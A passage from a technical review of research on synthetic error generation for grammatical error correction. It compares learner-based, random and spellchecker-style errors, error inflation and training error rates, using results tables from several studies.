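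The case for copying learners is much weaker. Errors based on learner statistics worked better than uniform errors for the Chinese and Russian groups but not for the Czech group. Even for the Chinese group, only the article proportions helped, and the confusion pattern did worse than uniform errors. Rozovskaya and Roth suggest that they had too little Czech data for reliable statistics. This is plausible, because the corrected essays contained 102 article errors by Czech writers, compared with 158 by Chinese writers and 224 by Russian writers. The 0.9% probability that Czech writers would write "a" for "the" is based on about two instances.

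The tests are also small. In the Chinese group, the gap of 0.1 points between article proportions and uniform errors is about two cases out of 1,713. In the Czech group, less than one case separates uniform errors from the confusion pattern. The Russian gap of 0.38 points is about eight cases out of 2,146. By the usual standard, a gap of eight would be statistically significant only if one system was right and the other wrong on no more than about 16 cases in total. Rozovskaya and Roth report no significance test.

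The statistics appear to come from the same essays as the test cases, which should have favoured the methods that copy learners. However, the confusion pattern was tried only at learners' own error rate, while the rows for uniform errors and article proportions show the best of several rates. The share of wrong articles in the training text therefore ranged from 9.2% to 21.6%, and some of the differences in results may come from the number of errors rather than their kind.

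Articles aren't a very demanding test, because a random error has only two wrong choices. Rozovskaya and Roth (2010), in *Generating Confusion Sets for Context-Sensitive Error Correction*, studied the ten most common prepositions in essays by writers of five first languages. The essays contained 4,185 of these prepositions, 352 of them wrong. An ordinary classifier considered all ten prepositions as possible corrections. A second one considered only confusions that writers with the same first language had made. When Chinese writers wrongly used "from", for example, the right word was always "of" or "for", so the classifier ignored the other seven alternatives. Restricting the choices in this way improved precision and recall. A third system, trained on artificial errors that also copied how likely each confusion was, did best.

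This suggests that it helps to match how often learners make each mistake, not just which mistakes they make. But none of the systems was trained on random errors, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the benefit came from making the errors realistic and how much came from having any errors in the training text.

### Whose mistakes to copy

Learners' confusions depend partly on their first language, so a corrector could use a different matrix for each group. Rozovskaya and colleagues tested this in 2017 on FCE essays by speakers of 11 languages. They did it without inserting errors, by using Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that scores each candidate word p as follows:

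score(p) = log prior(p) + Σ log P(f | p)

Here f stands for the features of the context, such as the neighbouring words, and P(f | p) is the probability of finding such a feature next to p. The prior is normally just the share of the candidates that p makes up in correct English. Rozovskaya and colleagues replaced it with one that depends on the writer's own word s:

prior(p, s) = C(s, p) / C(s)

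C(s) is the number of times learners wrote s, and C(s, p) is the number of those times when p was right. Suppose a learner has written "by". Frequency alone makes "of" (25%) a much more likely candidate than "with" (6%). The adapted prior gives 92.8% to "by" itself, 2.8% to "with" and only 0.3% to "of".

This is a cleaner experiment than inserting errors. All versions learned about context from the same collection of word sequences, drawn from a trillion words of text, and only the priors changed. The method also could not introduce invalid errors. However, the result applies to artificial errors only indirectly, because it measures how much the confusion pattern helps a corrector that learns it well.

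The table gives F1, the balanced score, for a system with no learner patterns, one with patterns from the other ten first-language groups, and one with patterns from writers who share the test writer's first language. The two sets of patterns came from equal amounts of learner data.

| Errors | No learner patterns | Other groups' patterns | Own group's patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 33.47 | 35.28 | 36.20 |
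| Prepositions | 21.19 | 23.63 | 24.25 |
| Verb agreement | 35.32 | 37.44 | 38.80 |

Error patterns from writers with the same first language and patterns from writers with other first languages both gave better results than no patterns, and these differences are statistically significant. For prepositions, patterns from the same first language raised precision from 18.41 to 23.80, while recall stayed at 25. Patterns from other first languages were enough to produce between 61% and 80% of the improvement. Using patterns from the writer's own first language added another 0.6 to 1.4 points.

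A rough pattern also seems to be enough for common errors. In a separate test with all groups combined, statistics from about 3,000 prepositions raised F1 from 28.16 to 30.69, and ten times as much learner data did no better, at 30.23. More data did help with agreement errors, which are much rarer. Their F1 rose from 37.00 to 39.20 with the small sample and to 40.30 with the large one.

The results vary a lot between languages, which the averages don't show. A group's own patterns worked better than those of the other groups in only 18 of 33 comparisons (11 languages and three kinds of error). The amount of data explains much of this variation. For verb agreement, the six groups with at least 43 errors all did better with their own patterns, and the five with 34 or fewer all did worse. For prepositions, Rozovskaya and colleagues recommend more than 200 errors, but that threshold looks too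 low. Their Chinese, Korean and Turkish groups each had between 213 and 224 preposition errors, and all three did better with the other groups' patterns.

How unusual a group's mistakes are should matter too. Greek has articles, and Greek writers' mistakes with English ones differ from the average. A superfluous "the" makes up 30.5% of their article errors, compared with 19.9% in the other groups. Rozovskaya and colleagues measured the distance between a group's errors and everyone else's as

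distance = √ Σ (tᵢ − oᵢ)² × tᵢ

where tᵢ is the percentage of the group's errors that are of kind i, and oᵢ is the percentage in the other groups. The distance is 83.6 for Greek and 43.4 for Russian, and switching to the group's own article patterns improved F1 by 5.3% for Greek writers and 1.4% for Russian ones. For verb agreement, the distance is 127.0 for Japanese and 49.1 for Thai, and the gains were 15.4% and 1.0%. The relationship makes sense, but Rozovskaya and colleagues picked these languages because they had responded differently, and the large Japanese gain rests on 43 errors.

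When a group of learners has too little data, error patterns from speakers of a related language may work nearly as well as the group's own. Across Russian, Polish, Spanish and Italian writers, the average F1 on prepositions was 22.40 without learner patterns, 23.62 with patterns from unrelated languages, 25.43 with patterns from the related language (Russian was paired with Polish, and Spanish with Italian) and 26.01 with the group's own. On articles, patterns from the related language scored slightly higher than the writers' own (33.11 against 32.90).

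Annotated errors may not even be necessary. *Contrastive Analysis with Predictive Power* (2016) describes a model that uses the grammatical features of a language to predict how often its speakers will make each type of error in English, and suggests using the predictions as priors in correctors. A writer's proficiency is also relevant. *Personalizing Grammatical Error Correction* (2020) covers 12 first languages and five levels of proficiency, and its best system adapted to both at once.

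### When an inserted change is not an error

A generator can match learners' mix of error types and still produce poor training data. Felice showed this with five types: articles and other determiners, noun number, prepositions, subject-verb agreement and verb form. Felice's program collected the corrections of these errors in NUCLE, the Singapore essays, and reversed them to put errors into 18,830 corrected learner sentences. Some patterns changed specific words, such as "has" to "have". Others applied to a whole part of speech, such as changing any singular noun to its plural, so the program could make errors with words that never appear in NUCLE.

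Felice calls this random insertion. Every pattern comes from a real correction, but the program ignores how often each one occurs, so a mistake that one student made once is as likely to be chosen as one that occurs on every page.

The resulting mix of error types was close to the real one in NUCLE. Articles and determiners made up 40.4% of the artificial errors and 42.1% of the real ones, noun number errors made up 23.8% and 23.9%, and no type was off by more than 2.3 percentage points. But when the artificial sentences replaced NUCLE as training data, precision fell from 29.84 to 13.48, while recall rose slightly from 8.83 to 9.74.

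Part of the problem is that some artificial errors are not actually errors. The pattern that turns singular nouns into plurals can change "modesty" to "modesties", which is nearly always wrong, but it can also change "the house" to "the houses", which is often fine. Felice's systems learned a table of phrases and their replacements, and an entry that turns "the houses" into "the house" can make correct text wrong wherever the phrase appears.

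The scores for individual error types fit this explanation. For noun number, recall tripled from 6.35 to 19.29, because the general patterns covered many nouns that students had not got wrong in NUCLE, while precision fell from 23.58 to 18.01. Recall did not rise for articles or prepositions, because there are few of them and the general patterns added hardly anything new. Their precision still fell, from 30.67 to 11.04 for articles and from 50.00 to 9.72 for prepositions.

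Artificial preposition errors are especially likely to be invalid, because several prepositions are often acceptable in the same place. Rozovskaya and colleagues had a native speaker check samples of 200 cases in which a corrector's first choice differed from the annotator's. In about 14% of these cases, at least two of the corrector's top three suggestions were acceptable. A program that swaps prepositions regardless of context will therefore produce a fair number of correct sentences.

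Invalid errors probably don't account for the whole fall in precision. The artificial corpus was about a third the size of NUCLE, and 84.93% of its sentences contained errors, compared with 19.75% in NUCLE. A system trained on mostly faulty sentences is likely to propose too many corrections even if every error is genuine. NUCLE also had an advantage because its writers were students at the same university as those who wrote the test essays. The experiment shows that the right mix of error types is not enough to make good training data, but it does not measure how much harm the invalid errors did.

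### Random against frequency-based insertion

If random insertion fails because it ignores how often learners make each mistake, copying those frequencies should help. In *Generating artificial errors for grammatical error correction*, Felice and Yuan (2014) tried several ways of copying them, inserting errors into 494 Wikipedia articles on the same subjects as the NUCLE essays. Felice gives fuller results for closely matching experiments.

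The simplest version copies only how often each type of error occurs. When it inserts an article error, it chooses the wrong article at random. The other four versions copy learners' confusions and take some of the context into account. One estimates, for example, that before a singular noun that needs "an", students write "an" 94.2% of the time, "the" 3.4% and "a" 1.5%. The table shows Felice's results from adding each kind of artificial error to the real data. These systems also used parts of speech to correct errors, so the figures for real data alone differ from those above.

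| Artificial errors added to NUCLE | Types of error covered | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 26.08 | 11.02 | 20.48 |
| Random insertion | all five | 21.76 | 12.84 | 19.10 |
| Frequency of each type | all five | 29.62 | 10.53 | 21.74 |
| Confusions by the word's part of speech | noun number, verb form | 31.00 | 9.98 | 21.81 |
| Confusions by word sense | articles, prepositions, agreement | 28.30 | 9.92 | 20.65 |
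| Confusions by grammatical form of the noun | articles, agreement | 27.63 | 9.92 | 20.36 |
| Confusions by meaning of the noun (place, time and so on) | articles, prepositions | 24.92 | 9.86 | 19.09 |

Random insertion raised recall and lowered precision, while most of the frequency-based versions did the reverse. The gains in precision for the type-frequency and part-of-speech versions are statistically significant only on a second version of the test, which accepts more corrections. None of the artificial data sets came close to NUCLE's F0.5 when used alone, and the best reached 12.85.

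The version based on type frequencies did well without copying particular confusions, which counts somewhat against the idea that they matter. Felice concluded that elaborate linguistic information was probably not worth the effort. However, only the type-frequency version covered all five types of error, so the others were at a disadvantage. The part-of-speech version had the highest precision even though it covered only two types.

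Prepositions are the exception, because choosing errors at random failed badly for them. Trained on artificial errors alone, the type-frequency system had a precision of 2.33 on prepositions. Felice blames swaps such as "in" to "at", which often leave a correct sentence. The version that considered the meaning of the noun had a precision of 9.86 and a much higher recall, and its F1 of 9.58 beat the 5.99 from training on real data. This supports copying confusions in context, but prepositions made up 79% of the errors in its training data, so the system had far more of them to learn from.

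The comparison with random insertion has a more basic weakness. Felice put the random errors into learners' corrected sentences and the frequency-based ones into Wikipedia text, and acknowledges that the difference in text may explain the opposite effects. The share of faulty sentences was also about six times as high with random insertion as with the type-frequency version.

Later experiments by Felice were better controlled and covered all types of error. He collected error patterns that occurred at least ten times in nearly two million sentences of the Cambridge Learner Corpus, and used them to put errors into text from the English Wikipedia and the Simple English Wikipedia. Every artificial data set had as many sentences as the real one and the same proportion with errors, 61.41%. Error types and patterns were chosen according to their real frequencies, with equal probability, or according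 to smoothed frequencies that made rare errors more common but mostly kept the ranking from most to least frequent.

Felice generated six data sets for each of these options by pairing each of the two source texts with each of three amounts of context. The table shows the average F0.5 score across the six.

| Frequencies of errors | FCE test, artificial only | FCE test, with real data | CoNLL-2014, artificial only | CoNLL-2014, with real data |
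|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 19.7 | 46.6 | 19.0 | 35.7 |
| Smoothed | 17.7 | 46.7 | 17.2 | 36.5 |
| Equal | 17.5 | 46.8 | 17.3 | 36.2 |
| Real learner data alone | | 46.0 | | 32.5 |

When the system learned only from artificial errors, real frequencies were better by about two points. Some of that advantage may come from having more errors, since these data sets averaged about 1.5 per faulty sentence, compared with 1.1 for those with equal frequencies. When the system also learned from real learner data, equal or smoothed frequencies were slightly better on both tests. Felice's explanation is that the real data already reflects how common each mistake is, so repeating the common ones adds little, while equal frequencies provide more examples of the rare ones.

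The additional training sentences do not explain the improvement over real data. Felice also replaced half of the learner sentences with artificial ones that used equal frequencies, keeping the total the same, and F0.5 still rose from 45.98 to 46.60. Precision rose by almost five points and recall fell by almost seven.

The program used the error patterns equally often, but each pattern had occurred at least ten times in learners' writing, so all of them were mistakes that people really make. The experiment therefore shows that a corrector with access to real data doesn't need artificial errors in lifelike proportions, but not that the errors could be of any kind.

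Felice also varied how many neighbouring words had to match before the program could insert an error, which should affect validity. When no neighbouring words had to match, the program turned "The port handles all of the international trade for the country" into "In port handles of the world wide trades because a country". The figures below are for systems trained only on artificial errors inserted into English Wikipedia text, using patterns made of specific words and real error frequencies.

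| Matching words required on each side | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.90 | 19.68 | 23.65 |
| 1 | 30.16 | 14.08 | 24.55 |
| 2 | 30.51 | 6.00 | 16.79 |

Using one word of context on each side raised precision by about five points and lowered recall by a similar amount. Adding a second word barely improved precision and cut recall by more than half. With two words on each side, a three-word error fits only where seven words in a row match the pattern, and many of the longer patterns in the learner corpus were phrases from letters, such as "I would be grateful if you could", which rarely occur in an encyclopedia. More context also reduced the number of errors per faulty sentence, from 2.37 with no context to 1.00 with two words, so validity was not the only thing that changed.

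Using context therefore produces fewer invalid errors but also less variety. Felice suggests instead dropping patterns that are likely to produce correct English, such as replacing "could" with "can" in any context, or filtering the altered sentences with a language model, as some researchers do with back-translation.

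## Should artificial errors be as frequent as real ones?

Several of the experiments above changed both the number and the kind of errors in the training text. Researchers who deliberately varied the number mostly found that systems do better when trained on text with more errors than learners make. The extra errors lead a system to propose more corrections, including more wrong ones, so the best error rate for the training text depends on how harmful false alarms are.

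### Why the natural rate makes a classifier timid

If the training text contains errors at the same rate as learners' writing, the written preposition is right about 93% of the time, so a classifier learns to rely heavily on that preposition and much less on the context.

In the FCE exam essays, when a learner has written "on", the right word is "on" 81.7% of the time and "in" 13.9% of the time. "On" therefore starts with an advantage of about 6 to 1, and a classifier that picks the more probable word will switch to "in" only if the context favours "in" by more than that. To change "by" to "with", the context must favour "with" by more than 33 to 1. Many real errors occur in contexts that favour the right word less strongly, so the classifier doesn't correct them.

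Making artificial errors as frequent as real ones makes sense if false alarms and missed errors are equally harmful. But a system that corrects almost nothing gets a low F-score, no matter how many correct words it leaves unchanged.

*The UI System in the HOO 2012 Shared Task on Error Correction* (Rozovskaya, Sammons and Roth, 2012) treats this as a case of a more general problem, in which a classifier tends to follow a feature that almost always agrees with the right answer and neglect the others. The problem arose in training on real learner errors, so it happens because errors are rare, not because they are artificial.

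### Error inflation

Their solution, error inflation, makes errors more frequent without changing which wrong forms are likely to replace a given word. Let M(l, s) be the entry in the confusion matrix for writing s where l is right, and let C be a constant between 0 and 1. For each l in the clean text, the program

- keeps l with probability C × M(l, l);
- writes a wrong form s with probability M(l, s) × (1 − C × M(l, l)) / (1 − M(l, l)).

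At C = 1, errors are as frequent as in learners' writing, and lower values produce more errors. The fraction in the second line multiplies the probability of every wrong form by the same factor, so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

For example, learners write "on" correctly 85.2% of the time. At C = 0.8, the program keeps it with probability 0.8 × 0.852, or about 0.682. The chance of an error rises from 0.148 to 0.318, so every wrong form becomes 2.15 times as likely. The probability of "in" rises from 0.076 to about 0.164 and that of "for" from 0.020 to 0.043, so "in" is still 3.8 times as likely as "for".

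The written word is now much weaker evidence. If the program inflates the errors for all prepositions in this way, and they are about as common as in the FCE essays, the advantage of a written "on" over "in" falls from 6:1 to about 1.4:1. Over all 12 prepositions, the share of examples with an error rises from 7.20% at C = 1 to 25.76% at C = 0.8 and 53.60% at C = 0.5.

Inflation distorts the relative error rates of different prepositions. Learners get "on" wrong 5.7 times as often as "of" (14.8% against 2.6%). At C = 0.8 the rates are 31.8% and 22.1%, so a classifier no longer learns that a written "of" is much more likely to be correct than a written "on".

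In 2012 the researchers applied inflation to the FCE essays, adding artificial errors to the real ones. With C = 0.8, the F-score for correcting articles rose from 28.97 to 32.02, and any value of C between 0.9 and 0.5 improved it.

### Results for three types of error

The fullest test is in the 2017 article by Rozovskaya and colleagues, which is also the source of the confusion matrix. They trained an averaged perceptron, a simple classifier that adjusts the weights of its features whenever it gets an example wrong, on text from Wikipedia and the *New York Times* with 3 million examples for articles, 5 million for prepositions and 1.8 million for verb agreement. The error statistics came from 100 learner essays, about 40,000 words. Using held-out learner data, they set C to 0.8 for articles and prepositions and 0.85 for agreement, then tested the classifiers on 244 other essays.

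The version trained on clean text again kept the writer's word unless its confidence in another word was high enough. The paper does not report F0.5, so the last column is calculated from its precision and recall.

| Errors | Training text | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | clean | 26.72 | 36.80 | 30.96 | 28.3 |
| | natural rate | 43.91 | 15.66 | 23.08 | 32.3 |
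| | inflated rate | 28.73 | 41.60 | 33.99 | 30.6 |
| Prepositions | clean | 26.07 | 22.80 | 24.32 | 25.3 |
| | natural rate | 56.12 | 7.33 | 12.27 | 24.1 |
| | inflated rate | 31.27 | 22.27 | 26.01 | 28.9 |
| Verb agreement | clean | 36.43 | 34.31 | 35.34 | 36.0 |
| | natural rate | 48.28 | 30.66 | 37.50 | 43.3 |
| | inflated rate | 33.00 | 72.99 | 45.45 | 37.1 |

The inflated rate gave the best F1 for all three error types. For articles and prepositions, training with errors at the natural rate gave a lower F1 than training with no errors, because recall fell sharply. All the differences are statistically significant. However, nobody trained a version with the same number of randomly chosen errors, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from copying learners' confusions.

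Inflated errors also saved a lot of annotation. A preposition classifier trained only on about 3,000 real learner examples had an F1 of 14.62, and one trained on 32,000 reached 26.73. A classifier trained on five million clean examples, with inflated errors added using statistics from the smaller sample, nearly matched that with 26.01. With 13 million examples, F1 rose to 29.48, compared with 26.43 for the same text without added errors.

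The perceptron's low recall at the natural error rate is partly a weakness of that kind of classifier. Naive Bayes, given learners' natural error frequencies from the same 100 essays, had a recall of 30.00 on prepositions, four times the perceptron's, and a precision of 31.42. It learned from far more text, which must have helped. It also counts overlapping word sequences as separate evidence, so it probably overweights the context enough to offset the weight it gives to the word the learner wrote.

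### When false alarms cost more

The ranking changes under F0.5. The natural rate now scores higher for articles (32.3 vs. 30.6) and verb agreement (43.3 vs. 37.1), but the inflated rate still scores higher for prepositions (28.9 vs. 24.1).

The correction counts explain the difference. The test essays contain 787 article errors. At the natural rate, the classifier corrected about 123 of them and made about 157 wrong proposals. With inflation, it corrected about 327 and made about 812 wrong proposals. Inflation thus added about 859 proposals, of which 24% were right. The share was similar for prepositions (26%) and agreement (27%).

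Additional proposals raise F0.5 only if the fraction that are correct exceeds 0.8 times the system's current F0.5. At the natural error rate, this threshold is 26% for articles, 19% for prepositions and 35% for agreement. Inflating the error rate raised F0.5 for prepositions because the natural-rate system scored so low that even mediocre proposals improved it. For F1, the threshold is half the current F1, or at most 19% here, so inflation raised F1 in every case.

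The order for articles reversed when Rozovskaya and colleagues took their statistics from all 1,000 training essays, with a recalculated F0.5 of 31.0 at the natural rate and 31.8 at a slightly milder inflated rate. The order for prepositions and agreement stayed the same. The comparison also puts inflation at a slight disadvantage, since the researchers reported F1 and presumably chose C to suit it. A value of C closer to 1, chosen to suit F0.5, might score higher than both versions in the table.

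A program that changes text automatically needs a precision above one half to avoid making the text worse, and only the natural-rate preposition classifier in the table has one that high. The inflated article classifier would raise the share of wrong articles from 5.1% to about 8.3%, according to the formula given earlier.

### Error rates for neural systems

Neural systems that translate faulty sentences into correct ones can become too cautious in the same way, because most of the words they have to produce are copies of the input. Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz (2016), in *Phrase-based Machine Translation is State-of-the-Art for Automatic Grammatical Error Correction*, found that 6.23% of the words in NUCLE, the Singapore essays, belonged to an error, compared with 14.97% in the CoNLL-2013 test set. They removed sentences from NUCLE to raise its error rate to the test set's, then used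 the remaining sentences to tune an older, non-neural system.

Junczys-Dowmunt, Guha and colleagues (2018), in *Approaching Neural Grammatical Error Correction as a Low-Resource Machine Translation Task*, did the same with the training data of a neural system. Removing correct sentences until 15% of the words in their NUCLE data were wrong raised F0.5 on CoNLL-2014 from 43.3 to 47.8. Recall rose from 17.3 to 20.8 and precision from 69.2 to 70.8. The F0.5 gain is larger than the variation of about 3 points between training runs of their first system. All the errors were real, and the change made the training data more like the text to be corrected. A realistic error rate therefore has to mean the rate in the text that a system will correct, which can differ a lot from the rate in the available corpus.

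They also gave errors more weight in training without changing the text. The model's mistakes on words that needed correcting counted Λ times as much as its mistakes on words that only needed copying.

| Λ | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5 | 20.8 | 46.6 |
| 3 | 59.8 | 28.8 | 49.2 |
| 5 | 54.0 | 30.8 | 47.0 |

Recall rose and precision fell, as with inflation. A middle setting worked best even though F0.5 favours precision, because the system proposed so few corrections at first.

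In *Controllable Data Synthesis Method for Grammatical Error Correction*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested ten rates of artificial errors, from 10% to 100%. They took 1.25 million sentences of news text and deleted, inserted or replaced words at random, in equal proportions. They pre-trained a model on each version, fine-tuned it on real learner data, and averaged the F0.5 scores of three runs. Pre-training at a rate of 10% made the final system considerably worse than no pre-training. Rates below 30% gave no benefit, 40% was best, and the scores changed little above that. Pre-training helped even when at least 80% of the words were altered.

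The best rate is several times the share of words that learners get wrong, but the real data also had a high error rate, about 34%. This is because Wang and colleagues had removed all unchanged sentences and counted every inserted, deleted or replaced word. A model pre-trained at 40% therefore moved on to data with a similar rate.

The threshold of 30% can't be general either, since the system that won BEA-2019 pre-trained successfully with an average of about 15% of words changed. Its errors were mostly words that resembled the originals, whereas those of Wang and colleagues were random. One of their examples inserts "Overmedicated" before "and running through June 2" in a news sentence about clinical studies. A model can learn to remove such words and copy everything else, which is poor practice for finding subtle errors. At higher error rates, it has to reconstruct more of the sentence,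 which may be why heavy noise helps.

Back-translation tends to produce too few errors, and a higher error rate helped here too. The system did worse after pre-training on a random sample of back-translated sentences than with no pre-training. When Wang and colleagues discarded the sentences with the fewest changes until the error rate reached 30%, F0.5 rose by 0.76 points. That gain is small compared with the differences of up to 1.8 points between three runs of a single model in the same study.

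### How many sentences should be free of errors?

A developer can also change the error rate by adding or removing sentences that need no correction. Omelianchuk, Atrasevych and colleagues (2020) did this in stages when training *GECToR*, a system that labels each word with an instruction, such as to keep it, delete it or replace it with a particular word. They trained it first on 9 million artificial sentences, all of them faulty, then on faulty sentences from real learner corpora, and finally on W&I+LOCNESS, in which about a third of the sentences are correct. The scores below are for the BEA-2019 development set.

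| After | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial errors, all sentences faulty | 37.0 | 23.6 | 33.2 |
| Real errors, all sentences faulty | 46.4 | 37.9 | 44.4 |
| Real errors, some sentences correct | 52.6 | 43.0 | 50.3 |
| Adjustment in favour of keeping words | 66.0 | 33.8 | 55.5 |

Omelianchuk and colleagues say that training in separate stages with and without correct sentences is crucial. But the third stage, which added the correct sentences, also switched to a smaller and better corpus from the same source as the development set. Training on correct sentences should make a system propose fewer corrections, yet recall rose along with precision, so the better data probably accounts for much of the gain.

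The last row involved no further training. The researchers added a fixed bonus to the probability of keeping a word, and let the system change a sentence only if the probability of an error somewhere in it reached a set minimum. They chose both values on the development set, which inflates that score, but F0.5 on CoNLL-2014 also rose, from 62.5 to 65.3. A developer can therefore train a system on many errors so that it learns to correct them, then set how cautious it should be.

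The frequency of artificial errors has to suit the text. In *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains*, Flachs, Lacroix and colleagues (2020) collected text from ordinary websites and had two experts correct it. About 25% of the sentences contained an error, compared with 68% in the FCE test essays. A leading system, which Kiyono and colleagues had pre-trained on artificial errors and fine-tuned on learner writing, had a precision of 55.11 on the FCE essays and 19.97 on the website text.

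Flachs and colleagues added or removed correct sentences in several test sets to isolate the effect of the error rate. Precision changed sharply, while recall stayed the same. Suppose a system makes 40 right and 20 wrong corrections in the faulty sentences of a text, and wrongly changes one in every ten correct sentences. If the text has 100 correct sentences, the system's precision is 40/70, or 57%. If it has 900, precision falls to 40/150, or 27%, although the system finds the same errors.

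Fine-tuning on 4,729 website sentences raised precision from 19.97 to 39.89 and lowered recall from 20.28 to 15.2. F0.5 rose from 19.98 to 30.0. Some of this improvement must come from learning the websites' style and subtler errors, but we would also expect training on mostly correct text to raise precision and lower recall.

Large language models may need more correct sentences in their training data than earlier systems did. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* points out that developers who train a network from scratch usually remove unchanged sentences to raise recall, whereas language models already have high recall. The paper proposes making two training pairs from each original pair. The model still learns to correct "Alice have a cat" to "Alice has a cat", but it also learns to return "Alice has a cat" unchanged. At least half of the training inputs then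 contain no error.

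## Does generic noise train as well as errors copied from learners?

The two best systems at BEA-2019 scored nearly the same after training on very different artificial errors. UEDIN-MS swapped words for a spellchecker's suggestions, which takes almost no learner data, while Kakao&Brain reversed corrections of learners' writing. Their scores don't show whether copying learners helps, because the teams also used different source texts, amounts of data and models. Researchers who held more of these factors fixed mostly found that learner-based errors train a better system, and that the advantage shrinks a lot once the system also has plenty of real data. Generic noise, meaning errors that take little or no account of what learners get wrong, worked better for some types of error.

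### Two kinds of error in the same text

White and Rozovskaya rebuilt both teams' methods and applied them to the same two million sentences of news text, about 50 million words. For each version, they trained four copies of the same kind of neural network from different random starting points, combined them, and tested the result on the W&I+LOCNESS development set and the FCE test essays.

The comparison favoured reversed corrections in one respect. That method took its learner edits from 2,000 W&I+LOCNESS training sentences, which come from the same source as one of the two tests. Both systems used these sentences to train a component that ranks candidate corrections, but only the reversed-corrections system also used them to make errors.

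| Artificial errors, no real training data | W&I+LOCNESS precision | Recall | F0.5 | FCE precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spellchecker noise | 30.55 | 10.71 | 22.29 | 39.88 | 13.65 | 28.81 |
| Reversed corrections | 33.93 | 12.24 | 25.05 | 32.43 | 10.05 | 22.43 |

Reversed corrections scored 2.8 points higher on W&I+LOCNESS but 6.4 points lower on FCE. These opposite results are due partly to the source of the edits, but more to spelling.

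### Why the order reversed

The next table gives F0.5 for some of the most common error types. The overall scores in this breakdown are a little lower than those above.

| Type of error | W&I+LOCNESS, spellchecker noise | W&I+LOCNESS, reversed corrections | FCE, spellchecker noise | FCE, reversed corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 63.37 | 6.69 | 63.36 | 10.33 |
| Noun number | 13.19 | 26.12 | 23.75 | 38.29 |
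| Verb tense | 7.34 | 20.14 | 9.34 | 15.27 |
| Punctuation | 28.87 | 38.13 | 21.21 | 18.61 |
| Determiners | 25.98 | 25.53 | 35.12 | 33.12 |
| Prepositions | 16.37 | 15.54 | 15.80 | 17.75 |
| Wrong verb | 4.57 | 1.57 | 6.09 | 1.29 |
| Wrong noun | 4.95 | 3.12 | 7.82 | 2.39 |
| All types | 20.37 | 23.87 | 26.51 | 21.26 |

Each system was good at correcting the types of error it had been trained on. The spellchecker method also scrambles characters, so its system trained on millions of misspellings. The method that copies learners' errors reproduces few misspellings, because few recur often enough in its 2,000 sentences. But it regularly switches nouns between singular and plural and changes verb forms, whereas a spellchecker offers such a change only as one suggestion among many.

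The same explanation fits errors in word choice. Reversed corrections rarely replace the right noun or verb with an unrelated one, and a system trained on them corrected only 0.31% of the wrong verbs in FCE. Spellchecker noise gives a system practice in noticing words that don't belong, though the system trained on it also scores very low on these errors.

Misspellings make up 9.9% of the errors in the FCE test and 5.2% of those in W&I+LOCNESS. In FCE, the system trained on spellchecker noise corrected about 236 of 452 misspellings, which was 40% of everything it got right. The system trained on reversed corrections corrected about 14. If we leave out spelling and recalculate F0.5 from the published figures, the system trained on reversed corrections scores higher on both tests, 24.6 to 16.0 on W&I+LOCNESS and 22.1 to 19.1 on FCE.

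The advantage of testing on the corpus that supplied the 2,000 sentences is clearest in punctuation. Reversed corrections scored nine points higher than spellchecker noise on W&I+LOCNESS but almost three points lower on FCE, probably because the sentences taught the program how commas are used in W&I+LOCNESS. Punctuation accounts for more than half of the additional non-spelling corrections the method made on that corpus. Its lead on noun number and verb tense, however, held on both tests. The size of the noun number lead is uncertain, because the system reportedly corrected 8% of these errors in one test and 55% in the other, and nothing about the essays obviously explains the difference.

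The scores for determiners and prepositions are nearly equal. This is surprising because only reversed corrections copy the prepositions that learners confuse. Perhaps deleting words at random is enough to teach a system to supply a missing "the". Reversed corrections also can't produce unnecessary articles. The result fits earlier experiments in which copying confusion patterns brought only small gains.

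The choice of generator also matters when a neural network makes the errors. *Comparison of Grammatical Error Correction Using Back-Translation Models* (2021) found that the types of error a system corrected well varied with the back-translation model that generated its training data.

### A spellchecker and ten times more text

A developer can cover a gap in the artificial errors with another tool. When White and Rozovskaya ran an ordinary spellchecker over the essays first, the system trained on spellchecker noise improved by only 0.7 points on W&I+LOCNESS and 2.2 on FCE, while the system trained on reversed corrections improved much more. The paper gives two slightly different sets of scores for the reversed-corrections system, between 28 and 30 on W&I+LOCNESS and between 30 and 31 on FCE. In both sets, it clearly outscored the spellchecker-noise system on W&I+LOCNESS and roughly caught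 up with it on FCE.

They then repeated the experiment with ten times as much artificial data, about 20 million sentences. The table shows F0.5.

| 500 million words of artificial data | W&I+LOCNESS | FCE |
|---|---|---|
| Spellchecker noise | 26.91 | 30.01 |
| Reversed corrections | 31.03 | 25.95 |
| Spellchecker noise, spellchecker run first | 26.41 | 30.37 |
| Reversed corrections, spellchecker run first | 34.94 | 34.15 |

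More text didn't make up for the generic errors. Without a separate spellchecker, the extra text raised the score for spellchecker noise by 4.6 points on W&I+LOCNESS and 1.2 on FCE, and the score for reversed corrections by 6.0 and 3.5. With the extra text and a separate spellchecker, reversed corrections led by about four points even on FCE, a test set that didn't favor them.

Since the two methods have different weaknesses, a mixture might work better than either. White and Rozovskaya suggested this but didn't test it. *Refining Czech GEC* found that pre-training on a combination of error sources beat pre-training on any single source.

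### Adding real learner data

White and Rozovskaya also mixed real learner data into the artificial training sets. The table gives F0.5 without a separate spellchecker.

| Real data added | Words of real data | W&I+LOCNESS, spellchecker noise | W&I+LOCNESS, reversed corrections | FCE, spellchecker noise | FCE, reversed corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.29 | 25.05 | 28.81 | 22.43 |
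| W&I+LOCNESS | 0.6 million | 32.85 | 35.90 | 32.50 | 32.06 |
| FCE | 0.45 million | 26.06 | 30.05 | 36.40 | 34.80 |
| FCE, NUCLE and Lang-8 | 13.5 million | 37.65 | 39.62 | 46.07 | 44.59 |
| All four | 14 million | 40.48 | 42.22 | 44.93 | 44.38 |

With all the real data, the gap on FCE shrank from 6.4 points to 0.6. On W&I+LOCNESS it started at only 2.8 points and ended at 1.7, though adding a small amount of real data widened it slightly. When the researchers ran a spellchecker first, reversed corrections scored higher on both tests, by 43.06 to 39.73 and by 45.06 to 44.34.

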